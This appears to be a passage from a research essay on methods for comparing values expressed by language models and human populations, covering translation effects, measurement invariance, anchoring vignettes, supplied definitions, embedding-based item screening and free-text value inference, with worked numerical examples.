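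These results matter for value questionnaires because they show how much translation can change an item even when it doesn't involve values. If a recipe needs three eggs per cake, two cakes need six eggs in Swahili as well as in English. When such a problem is unusually hard in Swahili, the cause must be something like the wording, a mistranslation or a gap in the models' knowledge of the language. A translated value item can have the same faults, but it has no correct answer to reveal them. A shift of 1.14 in the log odds could raise the share of models that call violence "ever justifiable" from 27% to 54%. A researcher would probably report this as a large difference in tolerance of violence, even if it came entirely from the translation.

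The percentages don't carry over to value questionnaires, and larger models may have less trouble with translated items. But there are signs that value items could be less stable than arithmetic items. On MMLU, the ranking of items by difficulty agreed better across languages for science and medicine (a coefficient of 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings) than for the other subjects, which include the humanities and social sciences (0.56).

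Discrimination, the counterpart of a factor loading, was far less stable across languages than difficulty. On MGSM, agreement between the 11 languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, while unrelated rankings would average about 0.09. If value items behaved the same way, it would be risky even to compare languages on how strongly a value is associated with something else.

The choice of anchors limits what this analysis can detect. If a clumsy translation makes every problem harder in Swahili, the anchors become harder too, and the method attributes the change to lower model ability in Swahili. The method also misses drift that affects every item in a value questionnaire.

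### Comparing models with populations

When researchers compare a model with people in many countries, the people have usually answered in different languages. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models the questions only in English and compared the answers with those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, a gap of 0.09.

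The gap could partly reflect differences between the countries' populations, such as their levels of education. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. The characteristics they measured are therefore not the main cause of the gap. Differences in values and in translation both remain possible explanations, since reweighting removes neither.

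The study relied on earlier survey research instead of testing for invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods's warning that World Values Survey measures are hard to compare outside advanced post-industrial democracies, and later cite the same work as evidence that the concepts are stable enough across the countries in their study. Those countries include several in the Balkans and the Baltic region, where agreement between the models and people was lowest, and the warning may apply to some of them.

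They also cite evidence of metric invariance for the 21 Portrait Values Questionnaire items. But an agreement score needs scalar invariance, because it depends on the level of the answers. The evidence also doesn't cover the other 26 of the 47 questions, which are not part of that questionnaire. Even if the survey were perfectly invariant across Europe, a model might still interpret the English questions differently from all the respondents.

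One result counts against translation as the main cause of the country gap. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in agreement on the Portrait Values items than on the whole set of questions. The Portrait Values items describe people in abstract terms, which are difficult to translate, whereas many of the other questions are about specific issues such as adoption by same-sex couples. If translation caused most of the gap, one would expect country to explain more of the variation on the Portrait Values items. This evidence is indirect, because countries may disagree more about specific issues than about general values.

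Translation has less effect on comparisons between social groups in the same country. Across the survey, people with more education and higher incomes agreed with the models more. Agreement differed by 0.039 between those who felt most and least comfortable with their household income. Eastern Orthodox and Muslim respondents agreed with the models less than Protestants did, by up to 0.051. These differences seemed largely the same across Europe, which would be surprising if they came from faults in particular translations. But neighbours can still understand a word in the same question differently, and Wightman and colleagues did not examine this.

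*GYROval* does not compare models with people, because nobody has given its 224 situations to a human sample. A model that chooses the emancipative option 70% of the time can be compared with other models, but not with Russians or Americans. The paper checks whether the models keep the same order when the conditions change, but does not test invariance. The English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90 on the emancipative scale and 0.79 on the secular one.

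A stable order is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the questions kept their meaning. Suppose three models score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 in English. If a Russian translation makes the emancipative option sound more attractive, they might score 0.53, 0.63 and 0.73. The order would be the same, but the translation would have raised every score without any difference in the models' values. Ten of the eleven models tested did move towards the emancipative option in Russian. When the researchers treated each situation as one observation, none of the individual changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

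Response bias is another possible cause. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 situations where the developers could identify its position automatically, and the order of the options was fixed. A slightly stronger preference for the second option in Russian would therefore look like a change in values.

### Dialects and communities within one language

Speakers of different dialects can often read the same questionnaire, but they may understand its words differently. In parts of Britain, for example, "ignorant" commonly means "rude". Someone from there who says it is wrong to be ignorant may be condemning bad manners, while someone from elsewhere may take the statement to be about a lack of knowledge. A language model has learned from both kinds of speaker, so its interpretation of the word may depend on the text around the question.

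Researchers could rewrite a questionnaire in a dialect and compare the model's answers with its answers to the standard version. Any differences could have the same three explanations as differences between languages. The new wording may mean something different, the model may have seen less text in the dialect, or it may express different values when it reads the dialect. The dialect also gives the model a clue about who is asking, and the model may adapt its answers to that person. Researchers would have to distinguish this adaptation from a change in the values the model expresses. Wedgwood and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 a user's country hardly changed how closely its answers matched those of people in that country, but a dialect used throughout a conversation might have a stronger effect than a single statement.

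Training separate models on different communities' writing avoids some of these difficulties. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on comments from Reddit's main Republican forum and another copy on comments from its Democratic forum. Both copies start with the same command of English and the same response bias, and researchers can ask them questions in identical words. But the training changes how each copy uses words along with the opinions it expresses.

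The word "suppression", used mainly for censorship in the Republican forum and for electoral districts in the Democratic one, shows how this could mislead. Suppose both copies rate how justifiable two practices are, giving 4 out of 10 to deleting political posts and 2 to redrawing districts to weaken a party's opponents. When asked how justifiable suppression is, the Republican copy might answer 4 and the Democratic copy 2. The Republican copy would seem more tolerant of suppression, although the two copies rate both practices the same.

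The opposite error is also possible. If the Republican copy gave 2 for deleting posts and the Democratic copy gave 2 for redrawing districts, both would answer 2 to the general question. They might still disagree strongly about each practice, but comparing their scores would show no difference.

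## Designs that hold meaning fixed

If researchers had asked both copies about deleting posts and redrawing districts, they would have seen where the copies agreed. Several designs collect such evidence. Each replaces the assumption that a word means the same to everyone with another assumption, which may be easier to check.

### Rating acts and asking what the word covers

In the most direct design, researchers describe particular acts without using the value word and ask respondents to rate each one. They ask separately which of the acts the word covers. For human respondents, *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* provides a tested way to ask the second question. The scale's developers wrote 66 short descriptions of possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and kept the best ten for each concept.

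With both sets of answers, researchers can split a difference in scores exactly. If a respondent answers the general question by averaging over the acts that the word covers, the score is

S = Σ w_i · r_i

Here r_i is the rating of act *i* and w_i is its weight. The weight is 1 divided by the number of covered acts if the word covers the act, and 0 if it doesn't. In the "violence" example, A's weights are 1/4 for the four physical acts and 0 for the other three, while B's are 1/7 for all seven. The difference between the two scores is

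S_B − S_A = Σ (w_Bi − w_Ai) · (r_Ai + r_Bi)/2 + Σ (r_Bi − r_Ai) · (w_Ai + w_Bi)/2

The first sum multiplies each change in weight by the average rating, which gives the effect of coverage. The second multiplies each change in rating by the average weight, which gives the effect of attitudes to the acts. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this formula in 1955 for comparing death rates. One population may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because they are more likely to die at a given age.

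A and B give every act the same rating, so the second sum is 0. In the first sum, the physical acts each lose 3/28 of the weight and their ratings add up to 6, so they contribute −0.643. The other acts each gain 1/7 and their ratings add up to 15, so they contribute +2.143. The total is 1.5, which equals the gap between 1.5 and 3.0, so coverage explains the whole gap.

The two versions of a commercial model discussed earlier differed in their ratings as well. The old version used "violence" as A does. The new one used it as B does and rated five of the seven acts one point lower, but its score still rose from 1.5 to 2.286. The formula splits the increase of 0.786 as follows:

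| Acts | Effect of coverage | Effect of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four physical acts | −0.536 | −0.393 |
| Insult, shop window, eviction | +1.929 | −0.214 |
| All seven | +1.393 | −0.607 |

The new version's stricter ratings lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and its wider use of the word raised it by about 1.4. The two effects always add up to the observed difference, but their exact sizes depend on a convention. The effect of wider use would be 1.5 with the old ratings and 1.286 with the new ones, and the formula takes the midpoint by averaging the two sets of ratings.

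This design assumes that respondents understand the descriptions of the acts the same way and that the list includes the acts they have in mind. The split also assumes that they answer the general question by averaging their ratings of the acts, which researchers can check by asking that question too. If B answered 6 instead of 3, B would probably be thinking only of evictions, and the formula would not apply. The ratings of the individual acts would still be comparable.

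The design can mislead when coverage itself expresses values, as with the community that calls beating a dog cruel. In the harm concept studies, people's breadth scores were related to their moral foundations and politics, but also to how inclusive their categories were in general. Some of the breadth may therefore come from moral concern and some from a habit of applying categories broadly. Researchers should report the effect of coverage instead of discarding it as noise. They should also collect the ratings and the classifications in separate conversations, because a model that has just called an eviction violent may rate it more harshly.

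### Anchoring vignettes

Respondents can also differ in how they use the answer scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's longest life expectancy but also its highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest rates. If we relied on self-reports, we would conclude that Bihar was healthier.

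King and colleagues' solution is to have respondents rate invented people on the same scale they use for themselves. They tested it on political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, rated from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). Respondents also rated five invented people who lack clean drinking water. At one extreme, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and is likely to win. In between, Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. At the other extreme, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

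These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. The person in a vignette has the same amount of say whoever reads it, so differences in the ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale. The simplest correction replaces each respondent's answer with its position among that respondent's own vignette ratings. With only Moses and Jane as vignettes, the codes would be 1 for below Moses, 2 for level with him, 3 for between the two, 4 for level with Jane and 5 for above her:

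| Respondent | Own say | Moses | Jane | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The first respondent gives the higher answer but has less say by the standard of the vignettes.

In 2002 King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted their long-ruling party out of office and China had seen nothing comparable. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. The surveys were pilot studies and had no independent measure of efficacy to check against, but the corrected result fits what is known about the two countries much better.

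The method relies on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the situation in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

Both assumptions can fail. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested them on older people in England who rated their physical and cognitive functioning. They rejected both, although a less strict test did not reject response consistency for cognition. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* examined people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mostly African ones, and failed within others, mostly Asian ones. The method may therefore be least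 reliable for cross-cultural comparisons, where it is most needed.

Vignettes have a more basic limitation for research on values, because they correct for how people use the answer scale but not for how they understand the question. King and colleagues explicitly assume that the question means the same to everyone. Suppose a survey asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they and the people in the vignettes tolerate violence. One vignette describes a landlord who evicts poor families but would never hit anyone. Respondent A doesn't count evictions as violence and gives the landlord 1 and himself 2. Respondent B does count them and gives the landlord 6 and herself 3. A rated himself above the landlord and B rated herself below him, so the correction replaces the false impression that B is more tolerant of violence with the false impression that A is.

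Vignettes could still be useful for language models, because response bias accounts for most of the variation between models on personality questionnaires. A model that adds a point to every answer should also add it to its ratings of invented people. But response consistency may fail if a developer has trained a model to describe itself as harmless and hasn't trained it to describe fictional characters that way.

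*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* describes an experiment that tests whether people use a rating scale the same way for themselves as for the people in vignettes. Participants rated their own health and later rated vignettes that were in fact descriptions of themselves. If they used the scale consistently, the two ratings should not differ systematically. Researchers could similarly describe a model's past replies as those of an unnamed assistant and ask the model to rate that assistant.

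The same vignettes can also show whether a standard has changed between two surveys. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* treats a significant change in the average rating of identical vignettes as a sign that people's frame of reference has changed. If the average stays the same but individuals' ratings fluctuate, the vignettes are unreliable. A company could have each new release of a model rate the same vignettes.

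### Supplying a definition

Researchers can also tell the model what a word means. A prompt might say that "violence" covers only physical acts intended to injure a person, and then ask how justifiable violence is. The model must then apply that definition throughout instead of using the word's usual meaning.

Older models followed the definitions they were given inconsistently. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) asked four models to sort posts into hate speech, offensive content and normal content, and swapped the definitions of these labels in some prompts. The swap lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.42 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. If GPT-4 had fully followed the swapped definitions, it would have given most posts the wrong label and scored much lower.

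The best recent models are far more reliable at following new definitions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on 1,244 questions that give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

Definitions helped less in real contracts. One contract in the study defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, so a distributor who must report misuse of the Trademarks need not report misuse of other names. When Wu and Xiao added such definitions to 1,500 questions about contracts, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but got 83 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the official answers, since a model had drafted them and two other models agreed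 with only 13 of the 20 they checked. Even so, a model that handles simple redefinitions may still misapply a definition in a complicated case.

Who writes the definition also matters. DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 70% of questions about an invented vocabulary without a definition, 71% with a definition it had written from general knowledge, and 97% with the definition from the source. If researchers want to know how a model judges "violence" as a particular community uses the word, they should therefore take the definition from that community's texts or members.

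Asking the same question many times is a poor substitute for a definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash at first got 229 questions about the invented vocabulary wrong, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Familiar words with new meanings caused the most errors, and for these words the model's stated confidence didn't help identify the wrong answers.

A definition also has to settle the cases that matter. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes how political scientists' datasets define "protest" differently. One dataset on Pakistan excludes all non-violent protests. A widely used system for coding news events includes them but excludes resignations and complaints by elites. A dataset on election conflicts counts those as protests too. The same news stories should produce different counts under each definition, so researchers can test a model by giving it a narrow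 definition and a broad one. If its answers are the same under both, it is probably ignoring the definitions.

The method fails when the definition contains words as uncertain as the term being defined. "Physical acts intended to injure" leaves open whether a slap injures a child. A definition such as "the unjustified use of force" would be worse, because the word "unjustified" already settles the survey's question. The results are also hard to compare with existing human data. People who took the World Values Survey answered without a definition, so their answers and the model's may concern different acts.

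### One model, two usages

Psychologists sometimes give bilingual people a questionnaire in both languages. If a person's values stay the same, a difference between the two sets of answers comes from the wording. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model that can apply two usages of a word. They ask it the same general question once under each usage, in separate conversations.

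For the two versions of the model in the earlier example, this would produce four scores:

| | "Violence" means physical acts | "Violence" covers all seven acts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| New version | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The new version is stricter in each column, by 0.5 points under the narrow usage and 0.7 under the broad one. The average, about 0.6 points, is the effect that the formula attributed to ratings. The design produces the same split without a list of acts, as long as the model switches usage completely and its answers change in no other way.

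In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested how well models switch to new meanings for familiar words. They gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings and asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, to translate sentences containing them. For example, the word for "programmer" was given the meaning "apple". The models used the new meaning in 75% of translations when it was from a different category than the old one, as with "apple", and in 80% when it was from the same category, such as another occupation.

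Some prompts presented the new meaning as part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin, which resembles asking a model to adopt a dialect. Models then used the new meaning in 78% of cases across categories and 82% within one category. If the old version switched to the broad usage only 80% of the time, its average score would be 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7, and researchers would estimate the effect of the broad usage as 1.2 points instead of 1.5.

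Models were less likely to adopt a new meaning for common words than for rare ones (71% against 79% across categories). Value words such as "fair" and "good" are very common, so they may be harder to redefine than the average noun. But most of the nine models are old and small, and GPT-6 Astra's results on redefinitions suggest that the strongest models now adopt new meanings more reliably.

Switching back can be equally hard. When Wu and colleagues included a new definition in the prompt but told the models to ignore any new definition, seven of the nine still used the new meaning most of the time. Researchers who test both usages in one conversation therefore risk letting the first usage influence answers about the second. Before asking for a judgement, they can check whether the switch worked by asking the model which acts the word covers under each usage.

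The other requirement, that attitudes stay the same, is not met if the description of the usage suggests a point of view. A model told to use "violence" as people did in 1850 may also imitate their opinions. The same can happen with bilingual people, since using a language may remind them of what its speakers expect. Simply listing the acts the word covers is less likely to cause this than naming a period or community.

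### Screening items with embeddings

The designs so far need respondents who can answer follow-up questions, but researchers can also examine the questionnaire itself. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted the 57 items in a recent version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire into vectors to find out whether the text alone would show which values go together.

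At first, all the items seemed similar, partly because they share much of their wording. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of all 57 vectors from each one. In an invented two-dimensional example, two items with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity of −1 shows the opposition between the items.

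Pellert and colleagues then compared the similarities between the questionnaire's 19 values with correlations in people's answers, pooled from 49 countries. The two sets of figures correlated at 0.74, so the item texts accounted for about 55% of the variation in how the values are related. The items and the theory behind them are available online, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers don't think this is crucial, since they never told the model they wanted to reconstruct the theory.

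The same procedure could help find items whose meaning has changed. Researchers would compute the item vectors twice, once with a modern model and once with a model trained only on older texts, such as those from before 1913. They would then compare each item's similarities to all the other items across the two models. Suppose an item's similarities to three others are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 in the modern model. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.5 in the historical one, the item's relation to the others has barely changed. If they are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the item needs a closer look. As with the local measure of word drift, the two sets of vectors don't have to be aligned.

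This may not have been tried yet. Pellert and colleagues used only present-day models and did not compare periods. For future work, they propose comparisons with data from individual countries and tests in several languages.

The screen assumes that an item's relations to other items change when, and only when, its meaning does. It would miss a drift that all items share, because subtracting the average vector removes any movement they have in common. It could also raise false alarms, because an item's vector could move with people's attitudes, as the vector for "prostitution" moved with senators' attitudes. Historical models are smaller and may represent whole sentences poorly, which would add noise. Researchers could measure this noise as they do for single words, by comparing models trained on different halves of the texts from one period. An item that stands out by more than this noise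 is a candidate for rewriting, as Yakura and colleagues did with items for their 1930 model, but the screen doesn't show how to correct the item's score.

### Inferring values from free text

Another option is to do without questionnaire items and infer values from what people or models write. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed a method that uses two language models as readers. GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks a text into short statements that reveal a value, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities". A second model, ValueLlama, decides whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The score for a relevant statement is

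w = P(support) − P(oppose)

and the writer's score for the value is the average over all relevant statements. Three statements that score 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3, for instance, would give 0.4.

Ye and colleagues applied the method to 791 blogs and to the free-form answers of 17 language models. Because the models don't choose numbers on a scale, their response bias can't affect the scores directly. With ordinary questionnaires, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively across the models, even those that should conflict, which is a sign of response bias. With the new method, compatible values tended to correlate positively and conflicting ones negatively. The new scores also predicted which models did better on a safety test with 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for questionnaire scores, though 17 models is a small sample.

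However, the orderly pattern may come partly from ValueLlama itself. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned in training how values are related, which made its scores more coherent. If so, the pattern is weaker evidence about the 17 models. For the blogs, ValueLlama's scores also agreed very weakly with those from an established method that counts value words, with correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 for the same broad value. Ye and colleagues give examples where word counting gets a text wrong, such as by scoring a mention of finding money as a desire for power, but the low correlations leave it unclear how accurate either method is.

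A single reader applies one standard to every text, which is an advantage over letting each respondent interpret a question. But the design assumes that the reader understands each text as its writer's community would. Suppose posts in the Republican and Democratic forums both condemn "suppression". A reader that takes the word to mean interference with elections may conclude that both groups care about voting rights, although the Republicans were complaining about censorship. With texts from 1600, a modern reader may take praise of a woman's "honesty" as evidence that the writer valued telling the truth, although the word often meant chastity.

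Ye and colleagues tested models only in English, and the people who checked how well the texts had been broken into statements had similar backgrounds. Researchers could have members of each community classify a sample of the statements, or repeat the analysis with a reader trained on texts from the relevant period. Any change in the scores would show how much they depend on the reader's understanding of the words.

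### Reporting anchors and bounds

Each of these designs relies on something having the same meaning for everyone, whether descriptions of acts, vignettes, a definition or a reader's judgement. Researchers should name these anchors and explain why they chose them. King and colleagues point out that relying on experts to declare certain questions free of bias leaves open how the experts know. Evidence from outside the scores, such as a survey of which acts people count as violence, is more convincing. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) offers statistical methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

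Studies should also report the results under other reasonable anchors, as Wallin and Huang recommend. In the earlier example with "violence", "abuse", "bullying" and slapping a child, the estimated difference in tolerance was either 0 or 1.2 points, depending on the anchor.

If researchers can't defend any single anchor, they can report a range. In that example, the true difference lies between 0 and 1.2, assuming at least one of the four items kept its meaning and all the loadings are 1. King and colleagues treat unclear vignette answers similarly. If someone gives Moses, Jane and themselves the same rating, their corrected code could be anything from 2 to 4, and the method records that range.

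Researchers can also set limits on the effect of meaning directly. If D is the observed difference between two groups, and the effect of meaning lies somewhere between L and U, the difference in values V must satisfy

D − U ≤ V ≤ D − L

Suppose a second community scores 1.5 points higher than the first on the general question about violence, and a pilot study suggests that its broader use of the word adds between 0.5 and 2.0 points. V then lies between −0.5 and 1.0, so the researchers can't say which community is more tolerant. If the estimated effect were between 0 and 1.0 points, V would lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and they could conclude that the second community is more tolerant, though not exactly how much more. Without any evidence about meaning, the effect could be almost as large as the scale, and the study should report only how people answered the question.

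A larger sample makes D more precise, but only evidence about how respondents understand the question can bring L and U closer together.
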